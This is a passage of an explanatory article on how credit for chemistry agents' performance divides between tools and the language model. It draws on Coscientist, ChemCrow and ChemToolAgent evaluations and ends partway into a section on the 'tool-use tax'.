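# Whether the capability of chemistry agents comes from their tools or from the underlying language model

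## What are the parts of a chemistry agent, and how can credit be divided among them?

A chemistry agent is a language model that can call on chemical software, databases or laboratory equipment while it works on a request. The first widely known examples, Coscientist and ChemCrow, appeared in 2023. Both planned chemical reactions and ran them on automated equipment. Researchers have since built many others for tasks such as predicting reaction products, searching the literature and working out a molecule's structure from measurements. When an agent succeeds, the credit may belong to the chemistry its language model learned in training, to the software it called, or to the combination. The answer matters for forecasting what these systems will be able to do, because models and chemical tools improve separately, and for deciding which of the two to restrict.

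An agent has three parts. The underlying model is the language model itself, including whatever training has stored in its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The tools are everything outside the model that it can call, from a calculator to a laboratory robot. The scaffold is the program that connects the two. It puts the request and a list of available tools into the model's prompt, checks the output for a tool call, runs the tool and passes back the result. A developer can rewrite the scaffold without changing the tools, and experiments that do this measure something different from experiments that remove tools.

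### Notations and tasks

Work on these agents repeatedly uses two ways of writing down a molecule. A systematic name spells out the structure in words, following the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). The painkiller paracetamol, for example, is N-(4-hydroxyphenyl)acetamide. SMILES, a notation from the 1980s, writes the same structure as a line of text, with letters for atoms, parentheses for branches and digits to mark where a ring closes. Paracetamol becomes `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`. Moving a single `c` from the right of the `(O)` to its left gives metacetamol, a related compound that no company has ever sold as a drug. Language models can read and write such strings, but one wrong character can produce a different molecule, which is one reason developers give agents dedicated software for handling them.

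Forward synthesis prediction means predicting the product of given starting materials. For example, 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride give paracetamol. Retrosynthesis works backward from a target molecule to materials that could make it, and is harder to score because a target often has several workable routes. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a chemist puts a sample in a strong magnetic field and records the radio frequencies at which its atomic nuclei respond. In a hydrogen spectrum, each set of equivalent hydrogen atoms produces a signal whose size is proportional to the number of those atoms, so the spectrum gives evidence about a molecule's structure and about how much of each substance a mixture contains.

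### One request through the loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the scheme that ChemCrow and many later chemistry agents use. Each cycle consists of a thought, an action and an observation. A thought is free text in which the model works out what to do next. It is added to the text the model works from but has no effect on the outside world. An action is the name of a tool and an input for it. The scaffold then pauses text generation, runs the tool and appends the output as an observation, and the model continues from there. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

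*ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with 29 tools and includes several of its working records in full. One concerns an exam question about a mixture of two common solvents, dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) and acetonitrile. Each solvent produces one line in the hydrogen NMR spectrum, and the acetonitrile line is three times as strong as the DMSO line. The task is to find the ratio of the two concentrations.

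The underlying model, GPT-4o, begins with the thought that it needs the number of hydrogen atoms in each molecule. Its action is a call to Name2SMILES, which turns a common name into a SMILES string, and the observation for DMSO is `CS(=O)C`. The model correctly takes this to mean six equivalent hydrogens. It makes the same call for acetonitrile and gets back `CC#N`, which has three. It then correctly sets six times the DMSO concentration, divided by three times the acetonitrile concentration, equal to one third. The solution is 1:6, but the model writes 1:9 and gives that as its answer.

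Both tool calls had returned correct results, so Yu and colleagues attributed the failure to the model's algebra. That seems fair, although the agent also had a tool for running Python code and would probably have found the right ratio if the model had used it to solve the equation. Another of their records shows that it can be hard to assign blame to one part, even when the record is only a few lines long. The question was which of fluorine, silicon, oxygen and calcium has the lowest electron affinity (roughly, the energy an atom releases when it gains an electron). The correct answer is calcium, but the agent's web search returned silicon and the model repeated it. Yu and colleagues class this as a tool error. But the model had begun by setting out the trends across the periodic table, which point to calcium, and a better model might have rejected the search result.

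### What the tools do

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, define a tool as a function that runs outside the language model and that the model uses by writing out the call and its inputs. They sort tools by whether they compute, perceive or act, and the same division works well in chemistry:

- Tools that compute take an input and work something out from it. Examples are a Python interpreter, a program that calculates a molecule's weight from its SMILES string, and a predictor of reaction products.
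- Tools that supply information fetch something the model may not have learned or may recall wrongly, such as an entry in PubChem (a public database of compounds), a price or a passage from a paper.
- Tools that act change something in the physical world. ChemCrow has one that sends a synthesis procedure to a robotic laboratory.

Many requests need more than one of these. On ChemCrow's page at PyPI, the public index of Python software, the sample request is for the molecular weight of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol. An agent can look up the SMILES string for Tylenol and then use that string to compute the weight, about 151 grams per mole.

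The distinction between software and laboratory tools matters for attribution because a better model can replace some tools and not others. A model that has learned enough chemistry may predict a product or recall a melting point without help, which reduces the gain from the corresponding tool, but it still needs equipment to run a reaction. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, puts agents that can call only software on a different level of autonomy from agents whose procedures control equipment while a person authorises the key steps. None of ChemToolAgent's 29 tools is a laboratory tool, so it belongs on the software level. ChemCrow's laboratory tool asks the user's permission before it launches a synthesis, which fits the review's description of supervised physical work.

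Model and tool are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because some tools rely on models. ChemToolAgent's tools for forward synthesis and retrosynthesis call a neural network at IBM that was trained on chemical data. Its PubChem tool uses GPT-4o to read the database entry and write a short answer. Its AiExpert tool passes a question to the same language model that runs the agent. An experiment that removes the tools from such a system therefore also removes some of the work done by language models.

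### Measuring each contribution

Researchers can run a weak and a strong underlying model on the same test, each with and without one set of tools. This gives four scores, where s(m, t) is the score of model m with tool set t. Researchers can calculate three quantities from these scores.

Gain from tools, for model m = s(m, tools) − s(m, none)

Gain from the better model, with tool set t = s(strong, t) − s(weak, t)

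Interaction = [s(strong, tools) − s(strong, none)] − [s(weak, tools) − s(weak, none)]

The interaction is how much more the strong model gains from the tools than the weak model does. If it is positive, tools and model quality reinforce each other, and if it is negative, they partly substitute for each other, so having one reduces the benefit of the other.

Two invented cases show how much it can matter. Figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, and differences are in percentage points.

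| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no tools | 20 | 10 |
| Weak model, with tools | 60 | 20 |
| Strong model, no tools | 55 | 30 |
| Strong model, with tools | 90 | 80 |
| Gain from tools, weak model | 40 | 10 |
| Gain from tools, strong model | 35 | 50 |
| Gain from better model, no tools | 35 | 20 |
| Gain from better model, with tools | 30 | 60 |
| Interaction | −5 | +40 |

In both cases, the best system scores 70 points higher than the worst. In Case A, the weak model with tools scores 60 and the strong model without them scores 55, so someone with only the weak model could make up the difference by adding tools. In Case B, the weak model with tools scores 20 and the strong model without them scores 30, so the tools help a great deal only when added to the strong model.

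In Case B, the tools' share of the 70-point gain depends on whether the tools or the better model is added first. If the tools are added first, while the model is still weak, they add 10 points, and the better model then adds 60. If the better model is added first, it adds 20 points, and the tools then add 50. The tools' share is therefore 14% in the first order and 71% in the second, and nothing in the data favours either order. In Case A the corresponding shares are 57% and 50%, so the order makes little difference.

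A common way to get a single figure is the Shapley value, which comes from the branch of game theory concerned with how partners should divide a joint profit. It takes every order in which the parts could arrive, notes what each part adds on arrival, and averages. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied it to the parts of language-model agents. For a system of n parts, the credit due to part i is

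φ(i) = Σ [ |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(G with i) − v(G) ]

where the sum runs over every group G of the other parts, |G| is the number of parts in the group, and v(G) is the score when only the parts in G are in place. With two parts, both weights equal one half. Case A then gives the tools (40 + 35)/2 = 37.5 points and the model (35 + 30)/2 = 32.5. Case B gives the tools (10 + 50)/2 = 30 and the model (20 + 60)/2 = 40. Each pair adds up to 70, as it should.

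Averaging splits the interaction equally between the model and the tools. In Case A it divides only 5 points, which is harmless. In Case B it divides 40 of the 70 points, and those 40 exist only when the strong model and the tools are both present, so attributing half of them to the tools is a bookkeeping convention. Averaging also hides what a practical reader would most want to know, which is that the benefit of giving the tools to a weak model differs fourfold between the two cases, even though the averaged credit to the tools is fairly similar (37.5 and 30).

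Ablation, the method researchers use most, has a related weakness. It removes or swaps one part of a working system and records the drop in score. In Case B, removing the tools from the best system lowers the score by 50 points, and swapping in the weak model lowers it by 60. These drops add up to 110 points, although the total gain is only 70, because both include the interaction between the tools and the model. Measuring every combination of parts avoids this double counting, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Yang and colleagues needed 16 for an agent with four parts.

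Real agents show interactions of this kind. When Yao and colleagues prompted the smaller versions of Google's PaLM model to use the ReAct loop on a question-answering test, it gave worse results than the three simpler prompting methods they compared. After further training on 3,000 worked examples, it became the best of the four. Some of the skill at using tools therefore comes from training the underlying model. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested the effect of adding a step in which the model reviews its own work, using two sizes of the Llama model on the same test. The step lowered a tool-using agent's score by 0.072 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with the 8-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.072 with the 70-billion-parameter one. The average effect is zero, even though the step changed both agents' scores. The smaller model's loss held up over ten repeated runs, but the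 larger model's gain comes from a single run.

Three further choices affect any figure for the split, even when the interaction is small. The first is which weak model to use for comparison. Researchers can remove an agent's tools but not its model, so the model's credit is always relative to some other model. If the two models are nearly equal, almost all of the credit goes to the tools. The second choice is the scale. In Case A, the strong model gains slightly fewer percentage points from tools than the weak model does, but it is also nearer to the ceiling of 100. On an odds scale, tools multiply the weak model's odds of a correct answer by 6 and the strong model's by about 7.4, so the sign of the interaction flips. The interaction in Case B remains large on this scale, with factors of 2.25 and 9.3. The third choice is the scaffold. An agent with tools usually runs inside a loop with long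 tool descriptions in its prompt, while the tool-free comparison answers in one go, so the measured gain from tools includes any benefit or harm from the loop.

Researchers hold three views on where a chemistry agent's capability comes from. The first is that it comes mostly from the tools. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) lean this way in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, which introduced ChemCrow. They present expert-designed tools as compensation for what language models lack, although they add that a tool is useless if the reasoning behind its use is flawed. The second view is that the capability comes mostly from the model. This view draws support from Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), who found in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* that the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold. The third view, held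 by Yu and colleagues, is that it depends on the task.

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Bran and colleagues kept the model fixed and removed the tools, while Ríos-García and colleagues gave their agents standardised tools and varied the model and the scaffold. In a situation like Case B, removing the strong model's tools would lower performance by 50 points and swapping in the weak model would lower it by 60, so each team could correctly report that what it changed had a large effect.

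## What did the Coscientist and ChemCrow experiments show?

Two teams independently built Coscientist and ChemCrow around the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Both used GPT-4 as the underlying model and compared its performance with and without tools. The agents beat GPT-4 alone on most tasks, but this does not prove that the tools made the difference, because the experiments were small and only one of them varied both the model and the tools.

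### Coscientist's design

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, describe Coscientist as a set of modules around a copy of GPT-4 called the Planner. The Planner takes a request in plain English and can issue four commands:

- GOOGLE passes a question to the Web Searcher, a second language model that writes search queries, reads pages and returns an answer.
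- PYTHON runs code that the Planner has written, for example to calculate volumes.
- DOCUMENTATION finds and summarises the relevant parts of an equipment manual.
- EXPERIMENT sends code to laboratory hardware, or gives a person a procedure to carry out by hand.

In the best-known demonstration, the team asked Coscientist to carry out the Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, two standard ways of joining carbon-based fragments with a palladium catalyst. It had a liquid-dispensing robot and a plate of stock solutions, only some of which suited each reaction. Coscientist looked up the reactions online, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. About half of the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. Chemical analysis found the expected product in both mixtures.

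Over repeated runs, Coscientist never chose phenylboronic acid, a Suzuki ingredient, for the Sonogashira reaction. GPT-4 may have learned the difference between the two reactions in training, or it may have just read about it through web search. The demonstration cannot show which, because the team did not repeat the task with a weaker model or with web search turned off.

*CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery* (Duffy, 2023), the announcement from Carnegie Mellon University, where most of the team worked, quoted David Berkowitz of the US National Science Foundation, who called the result "far more than the sum of its parts". In the terms used above, he was claiming a large positive interaction, which only one of the team's tests could have measured.

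### Seven syntheses, with and without web search

In that test, Boiko and colleagues asked several systems for a detailed synthesis of each of seven compounds: paracetamol, aspirin, ibuprofen, nitroaniline, phenolphthalein (an acidity indicator), ethyl acetate (a solvent) and benzoic acid (a preservative). Two were versions of the Web Searcher, one running on GPT-4 and the other on its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The other systems, which had no tools, were GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Falcon-40B-Instruct, one of the best open models of the time. Human labellers scored the answers on a five-point scale, with anything below 3 counting as a failure.

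| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Chemically accurate and very detailed |
| 4 | Accurate and detailed, but without quantities |
| 3 | Correct chemistry, but no step-by-step procedure |
| 2 | Extremely vague or unworkable |
| 1 | Wrong, or did not follow the instructions |

GPT-4 with search scored 5 in every trial for paracetamol, aspirin, nitroaniline and phenolphthalein. It was also the only system to reach a 3 on ibuprofen, which every tool-free model got wrong. Most tool-free models also failed on nitroaniline. Adding the nitro group directly to aniline gives a mixture with very little of the wanted product, although general chemical knowledge suggests that route. Without search, only the GPT-4 models found a correct route, and they did so only sometimes.

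On ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, however, GPT-4 with search scored lower than some of the tool-free models. Boiko and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two compounds are so common. Presumably the models' training data included many recipes for them, so searching could add little and might return a worse one.

The model mattered too. Without tools, the GPT-4 versions did best and Claude 1.3 came close, while GPT-3.5 did much worse and Falcon failed in most cases. GPT-3.5 also did worse than GPT-4 when both had search.

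The test covered GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, each with and without search, which are the four combinations needed to estimate an interaction between model and tool. GPT-3.5 with search fell behind mainly because it did not follow formatting instructions, so its low scores are weak evidence of whether a weaker model can use chemistry it finds online. A scaffold that tolerated formatting errors might have narrowed the gap.

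The scale also makes the scores harder to interpret, because answers that score 3, 4 or 5 are all chemically correct and differ only in detail. A web page with a full recipe supplies quantities and steps, so search can raise an answer from 3 to 5 without correcting any chemistry. The ibuprofen result is better evidence for the value of search, because there search changed a failing score to a passing one.

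### A laboratory language that GPT-4 had not learned

The clearest example of a tool supplying what the model lacked involves Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments remotely from code its customers write in the company's own Symbolic Lab Language. Boiko and colleagues describe this language as unknown to GPT-4, and they tested whether Coscientist could use it with the help of its documentation.

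The researchers first gave Coscientist a guide to all the available experiment functions, and it found the right ones for every request they tested. Next, they had a separate copy of GPT-4 summarize the documentation for one function, which runs high-performance liquid chromatography (a method for separating and measuring the substances in a sample). The Planner used the summary to write code, which the cloud laboratory ran successfully on a caffeine sample. In a third test, the system searched a catalogue of 1,110 stock samples and returned the ones that matched a search term.

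This case is clearer than the synthesis test because GPT-4 had never learned the language, so its knowledge of the syntax almost certainly came from the documentation. In the synthesis test, GPT-4's training data very probably included some of the many published routes to ibuprofen, so the search may have supplied new information or only helped it pick the right route from what it had partly learned in training. The article gives no score for GPT-4 without the documentation, but it would probably have been close to zero.

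The documentation was necessary, but GPT-4 still had to read its description of an unfamiliar language and write a valid program in it. The team did not test whether GPT-3.5 could do the same, so the result does not show how good a model has to be to benefit from the documentation. The cloud laboratory's own software also contributed some of the chemistry by choosing the separation column and the solvents. A valid program did not guarantee a good measurement either, as the instrument injected an air bubble along with the caffeine.

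Something similar happened during the palladium reactions. The robot had a heating and shaking module that its manufacturer released after GPT-4's training data ended. The Planner's first program used the wrong command name for the module and failed. Coscientist then looked up the documentation and corrected the program, which ran. This is a single case, but it is useful because the same model failed at a step without the documentation search and succeeded with it.

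### Improving yields without chemistry software

Boiko and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without chemistry software. They used two published datasets in which chemists had measured the yield of a reaction (the share of the possible product that they obtained) under every combination of a set of conditions. One covered a Suzuki reaction and the other a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen. The team turned the datasets into a game in which GPT-4 chose a combination each round, such as a particular base and solvent, and gave a chemical reason for the choice. It then received the yield from the dataset and commented on it in the next round. It had at most 20 rounds, enough to try about 5% of the combinations in the first dataset and 7% in the second.

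The team scored each choice by its normalised advantage:

Normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) / (best yield − average yield)

A score of 1 means the model found the best conditions, and 0 means it did no better than a random choice. If the average yield were 40% and the best 90%, for example, conditions that gave 65% would score 0.5.

GPT-4's scores rose over the rounds, which suggests it was learning from earlier results. Its first guesses were better when the prompt included ten yields from random combinations, but it reached the same level by the end without them. Writing the compounds as SMILES strings instead of names made little difference. In the Suzuki game, GPT-4 also beat standard Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. That method may use more of its rounds to explore, which would lower its round-by-round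 scores. The team therefore recommends comparing the best yield found up to each point, and GPT-4 was ahead on that measure too.

GPT-4 may have seen these datasets in training. Boiko and colleagues could not rule this out, but they would have expected better first guesses if it had. If GPT-4 was not relying on memory, its performance in the game shows a chemical skill that came from the underlying model, without specialist tools.

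GPT-3.5 produced very few usable results in the Suzuki game, because it mostly failed to write its choices in the required data format. This is much the same failure as in the synthesis test. A scaffold can run only commands it can parse, so a model must keep to the format to use any tool at all. Part of GPT-4's contribution to Coscientist was reliable formatting, which has little to do with chemistry.

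### ChemCrow and its expert graders

ChemCrow had far more specialised chemistry software than Coscientist. Its 18 tools included literature search, name-to-SMILES converters, price and patent lookups, safety checks, and IBM programs that predict reaction products, plan syntheses and run them on a robotic platform.

With these tools, ChemCrow planned and made the insect repellent DEET and three known catalysts. Bran and colleagues say that a person with the same tools could probably have obtained the same result by using them one at a time. The language model chose the tools, connected them and dealt with errors. For instance, IBM's planner often produces procedures that the robot rejects, such as ones with too little solvent, and a person normally has to fix them. ChemCrow revised the procedures until the robot accepted them.

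To measure how much the tools helped, Bran and colleagues worked with chemists to write 14 tasks, which ranged from planning the synthesis of a drug to explaining a reaction mechanism. They gave each task to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 alone, prompted to act as an expert chemist. Four chemists then graded the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completion of the task, and said which answer they preferred. According to their supplement, Bran and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers and had a language model rewrite ChemCrow's output in an ordinary assistant's style, so that the chemists could not easily tell which system had produced it.

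ChemCrow scored higher than GPT-4 alone on chemical correctness and task completion, and the chemists preferred its answers overall, especially on the harder tasks. The two systems were similar in quality of reasoning, which the team had expected because GPT-4 did the reasoning in both. A language-model grader scored GPT-4's answers higher, though they were fluent but often wrong, and the team concluded that such graders could not replace chemists.

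The often-quoted scores for ChemCrow come from an earlier evaluation in the preprint *ChemCrow* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), where the agent had 13 tools and faced 12 tasks. The authors graded the answers themselves and acknowledged that an impartial team should redo the grading. They gave ChemCrow 9.25 out of 10 for accuracy against 4.79 for GPT-4, and 9.62 against 6.87 for completing the task. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* repeats the accuracy scores almost exactly. The published ChemCrow paper uses the four-chemist panel and shows its average scores in a chart. Its text supports ChemCrow's advantage over GPT-4 but doesn't repeat the preprint's scores.

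One of the harder tasks was to plan a synthesis of Takemoto's catalyst, a compound that helps produce one mirror-image form of a molecule over the other. ChemCrow proposed a single step that joins two ready-made compounds, and specified the quantities, temperature and reaction time. GPT-4 without tools proposed six steps, several of them unnecessary, that would not have produced the catalyst.

GPT-4 did better than ChemCrow on easy tasks about well-known compounds, such as the synthesis of DEET and paracetamol. Bran and colleagues attribute this to memorised training data, which let GPT-4 give fuller answers. ChemCrow also made DEET on the robot, but the chemists thought GPT-4's written answer was better, so for DEET the tools were indispensable only for the physical work.

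The two teams' results on simple compounds do not quite match. In Boiko and colleagues' test, GPT-4 with web search got full marks for paracetamol and aspirin, but Bran and colleagues say GPT-4 may do better without tools on the same two drugs. The difference may come from the tools and the grading. Detailed recipes score higher on Boiko and colleagues' scale, and a web page can provide them. ChemCrow was instructed to favour its tools over what GPT-4 already knew, and its planning software tends to return a short list of operations with little detail.

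### How far the results support crediting the tools

Only the synthesis test varied both the model and the tools:

| Test | Models | Tools | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist, seven syntheses | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, plus two others without tools | Web search or none | Human scores from 1 to 5 |
| Coscientist, cloud laboratory | GPT-4 | Documentation throughout | Whether the code ran |
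| Coscientist, yield game | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | No chemistry software | Measured yields |
| ChemCrow, 14 tasks | GPT-4 | All 18 tools or none | Grades from four chemists |

The ChemCrow evaluation kept the model fixed, so it cannot show how much of the agent's performance depended on GPT-4. The same 18 tools might have added almost nothing to GPT-3.5 if it had struggled to format tool calls, as it did in Coscientist.

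The samples are also very small. Bran and colleagues report 56 human ratings (four chemists times 14 tasks), but four ratings of the same answer are much less informative than ratings of answers to four different tasks. The supplement lists no scores for one of the 14 tasks, in which a safety check stopped the run. If each task were a coin toss between two equally good systems, one of them would still win at least 11 of the 14 about 6% of the time.

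The choice of tasks probably favoured ChemCrow. The team designed them to test how well language models use chemistry tools, and several require things that a model without tools can hardly provide. One task was to plan a synthesis of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin and calculate the cost of the ingredients. In the preprint's version of this task, GPT-4 attempted a full synthesis and got it wrong, while ChemCrow started from a commercially available compound that needs only one more reaction to become atorvastatin. ChemCrow's answer earned a high grade and is sensible for someone who wants the drug, but it reflects access to a supplier's catalogue more than an ability to design a difficult synthesis. The team acknowledges implicit bias in its choice of tasks.

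Both teams relied on human judgement, which they admit is imperfect. Boiko and colleagues call their labelling inherently subjective. In the ChemCrow study, GPT-4's chemical names often did not match the reactions it described, so someone had to interpret the answers before the chemists could grade them. Restyling ChemCrow's answers may not have hidden their origin completely, since exact quantities and reaction times could still have revealed it.

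A more basic limitation is that the team added all 18 tools at once, so the evaluation can't show which ones produced the gain. It could have come mostly from the IBM planner, or from a simple name converter that prevented early errors. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the scaffold. Running GPT-4 in ChemCrow's ReAct loop with an empty tool list would have done so. Later experiments often isolate the effect of tools better. For example, *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* gave a single model a single code tool, which raised its score from 51.7% to 65.7%.

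Outsiders could not easily run the missing comparisons on Coscientist because Boiko and colleagues withheld the full code and prompts for safety reasons and released only a simpler version. Other researchers have since rerun ChemCrow with newer models.

### When the tools are right and the answer is wrong

In the supplement, Bran and colleagues repeat their caveat about flawed reasoning and write that tools "cannot fully rectify" it. Two of their examples support this.

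In one test, the ChemCrow team ran the same task five times to see whether the agent gave consistent answers. ChemCrow had to predict what happens when hydrogen reacts with a molecule containing a carbon–carbon triple bond, first with a mild catalyst and then with a stronger one, and to explain the difference. The prediction tool returned the correct products every time. The second product was `CCc1ccc(Cl)cc1`, in which the triple bond has become a single bond. In two of the five runs, GPT-4 misread this string as a molecule with a double bond and based a wrong explanation on that misreading. All five answers recorded in the preprint also contain an error that the team does not mention. They call the first product a "cis" alkene, a label for one of two possible arrangements around a double bond. This product's double bond is at the end of a chain, where the two arrangements are identical.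 GPT-4 was probably repeating the textbook rule for the mild catalyst without checking it against the structure.

The second example is a version of the atorvastatin task in which ChemCrow had to decide whether making the drug was cheaper than buying it. It found ingredient prices of 9, 63 and 19 dollars and used a calculator to add them correctly to 91 dollars. It found that 1 milligram of atorvastatin cost 6 dollars and concluded that buying was cheaper. But the main ingredient came in a 250-milligram pack, and 250 milligrams of atorvastatin would cost 1,500 dollars at that price. Bran and colleagues attributed the mistake to both the model's poor grasp of quantities in reactions and a lack of suitable tools. The first explanation seems more convincing, since ChemCrow already had the prices and a calculator and only needed to compare equal amounts.

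The ChemCrow team also thinks that good reasoning cannot make up for poor tools. They think it would be unreasonable to expect ChemCrow to outperform the synthesis planners it relies on, although it might gain from combining several of them. They expect future progress to come from better chemical software and language models that understand more chemistry.

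## Do tools help on every kind of chemistry task?

They do not. Tools raise scores a great deal when a program can do the central step of a task, such as predicting a reaction product. They can lower scores on exam-style questions that the model could have answered by reasoning. The Coscientist and ChemCrow evaluations covered too few tasks to show this difference. The best evidence for it comes from ChemToolAgent, the 29-tool agent that Yu and colleagues first described in November 2024. (Yu, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Tooling or Not Tooling?*, the published version, call the same agent ChemAgent.)

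### ChemToolAgent's test questions

Yu and colleagues started from ChemCrow's tools, some of which no longer worked. They improved 6 of them and wrote 16 new ones. They ran the agent with two underlying models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best available in 2024. For comparison, they had each model answer the same questions step by step without tools. The questions came from four sets:

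- SMolInstruct has 14 types of specialised task, and the team drew 50 questions from each, or 700 in all. The tasks include converting between names and SMILES strings, predicting properties such as toxicity, forward synthesis prediction and retrosynthesis.
- MMLU-Chemistry has 70 multiple-choice questions at high-school and college level.
- SciBench-Chemistry has 223 college-level calculation questions.
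- GPQA-Chemistry has 93 multiple-choice questions at graduate level.

### Large gains on specialised tasks

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the specialised tasks. The last column gives results for neural networks built for the task, which ran without a language model.

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with tools | Claude | Claude with tools | Specialised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
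| Forward synthesis prediction | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 | 78 |
| Retrosynthesis | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| SMILES to systematic name | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 | 54 |
| Side effects | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 | 70 |
| Toxicity | 36 | 82 | 50 | 58 | 90 |
| Molecule from a description | 10 | 28 | 12 | 44 | 32 |

On forward synthesis and retrosynthesis, the agents scored almost the same as a specialised network by itself. The language model needed some skill to recognise the task, call the right tool and pass on the answer, but nearly all of the chemistry came from the tool.

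The choice of model made little difference on these two tasks. On forward synthesis, Claude scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o without tools and 2 points higher with them, a difference of one question out of 50. The interaction, as defined in the first section, is −8 points, so tools partly substituted for a better model. On retrosynthesis, the two models tied both with and without tools.

The zeros for retrosynthesis understate what the models knew, because a workable route scored nothing unless it exactly matched the reference. Yu and colleagues also measured how closely the proposed starting materials resembled the reference ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. Without tools, GPT-4o scored 36 and Claude scored 46; with tools, both scored about 78. The gain is still large, but even without tools the models were evidently not proposing materials at random.

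The agents probably beat the specialised network at name conversion because their tool could look up a molecule in databases before falling back on a neural network. Such a tool is most useful for molecules that are already catalogued.

The last two rows of the table show that the model can still matter on a specialised task. Both agents had the same toxicity predictor, yet Claude scored 58% and GPT-4o 82%. Claude may have overruled the predictor or consulted other sources. In producing a molecule from a written description, tools widened Claude's lead from 2 points to 16, and Claude with tools scored higher than the specialised network. This task is more open-ended, and the agent tried a wider variety of tools on it. With 50 questions per task, a 16-point lead could be partly luck.

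### Losses on exam-style questions

On the three exam-style sets, tools lowered the score in five of six comparisons. These figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Question set | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with tools | Claude | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Chemistry | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| SciBench-Chemistry | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| GPQA-Chemistry | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

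The exception is Claude's 5.2-point gain on the calculation questions, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its frequent use of Python. GPT-4o had the same Python tool but did not improve.

On the graduate-level questions, Claude led GPT-4o by 11.8 points without tools and 12.1 points with them. Tools lowered both models' scores by about the same amount. This is the opposite of the result on forward synthesis, and it makes sense if the answers depended on the models' own knowledge and reasoning.

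Some of these losses are small in absolute terms, since a fall of 6.7 points on 93 questions is about six questions. The MMLU-Chemistry figures probably also exaggerate the effect, because the team had removed questions that every system answered correctly in preliminary tests, and any difference is larger as a share of those that remain. But both models scored lower on both general-knowledge sets, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the losses.

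The losses also depend on the prompt. When Yu and colleagues added five worked examples to it, Claude with tools rose from 70.0% to 82.9% on MMLU-Chemistry and overtook Claude without tools, which scored 78.6% when also given examples. GPT-4o with tools improved to 75.7% but stayed below its tool-free score of 79.0%. The examples helped the agents much more than the tool-free models, presumably because they showed how to fit tool calls into a solution. At least part of the original loss therefore came from poor use of the tools, which better prompting or training could reduce.

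### Where the agent's errors came from

To find out why the agent failed, a chemist and two doctoral students examined the GPT-4o version's mistakes on SMolInstruct and MMLU-Chemistry. They sorted the mistakes into tool errors, reasoning errors and errors in calling a tool, such as giving it input in the wrong format.

Of 102 errors on the specialised tasks, over 99% were tool errors, mostly wrong predictions by neural networks. Better prediction software would fix these, but a better language model would help only if it could recognise a wrong prediction. Of 64 errors on the high-school and college questions, over 90% were reasoning errors.

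In two of the reasoning errors, correct tool output still led to a wrong answer, as with the solvent question in the first section. One question was what remains after 1 gram of rubidium reacts with 1 gram of bromine. The agent used Python to convert the masses correctly into 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine. It then worked out that this much rubidium needs only 0.00585 moles of bromine. Some bromine would therefore be left over, but the agent concluded that the bromine would run out first.

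The other question concerned a carbon NMR spectrum from a 600 MHz spectrometer. The 600 MHz is the frequency for hydrogen, and carbon's is about a quarter of that. The agent overlooked this and used Python to multiply by 600, so its answer was about four times too large.

The percentages make the error categories look more clear-cut than they are. One error attributed to the tools came from a question about whether the drug paricalcitol is classified as a hazardous substance with documented toxicity. The toxicity predictor gave a probability of 7.85%, but PubChem listed the compound as fatal if swallowed. The agent followed PubChem and answered yes, while the dataset's answer was no. The agent's answer seems reasonable given the wording of the question, and the dataset may be wrong.

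Yu and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why tools led to more reasoning errors. The first is cognitive load. A single model has to understand the question, choose tools and interpret their output, all within a longer and more complicated prompt, and this may disrupt its work on the question. The second is that tools may confuse the model by returning results that are wrong or that conflict with what it has learned. In one of their examples, the agent called no tool. It wrote that tetrahedral complexes can exist in mirror-image forms, then chose the answer that they never do. Tool output cannot explain that mistake, but GPT-4o might also have made it without the tool loop. The error analysis cannot show whether the tool loop causes such mistakes, because the team did not examine the tool-free models' mistakes in the same way.

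### The tool-use tax

Separating these explanations requires a control agent that follows the tool-calling procedure but gains nothing from the tools. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built one in *Are Tools All We Need?*, and they call the harm done by the procedure the "tool-use tax". They tested three fairly small models (GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B) on school mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions, not on chemistry.

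They added one part of the tool-using setup at a time. The model first reasoned normally, then reasoned in the format of a tool-using agent but without tools. Next it could call tools that returned only a placeholder, and finally it had working tools. On the mathematics problems, where the main tool was a calculator, the percentages of correct answers were:

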